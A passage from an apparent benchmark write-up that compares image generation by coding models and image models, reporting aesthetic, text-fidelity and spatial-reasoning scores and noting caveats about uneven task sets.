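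The coding models' pictures are less attractive. When GPT-4.1 rated aesthetic quality from 0 to 10, both coding models scored 4.61, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Seedream 5.0 Pro, an ordinary image model, scored 4.62, so the gap is not always large. Code probably suits diagrams and posters better than portraits.

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests, rewriting prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 in one and writing code in the other. Its overall scores were fairly close, at 33.0 for rewriting and 37.5 for code, and its text fidelity scores were almost equal, at 62.2 and 62.5. Code scored well above rewriting on quantity and precision (31.6 against 24.3) and on spatial reasoning (28.2 against 12.5). This suggests that a language model can supply much of the missing reasoning in words, but that the image model still loses exact numbers and positions when it draws. The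 comparison isn't perfectly even, because the coding models had internet access and the benchmark drops tasks that its judge cannot mark, so each system is scored on a different set of tasks.
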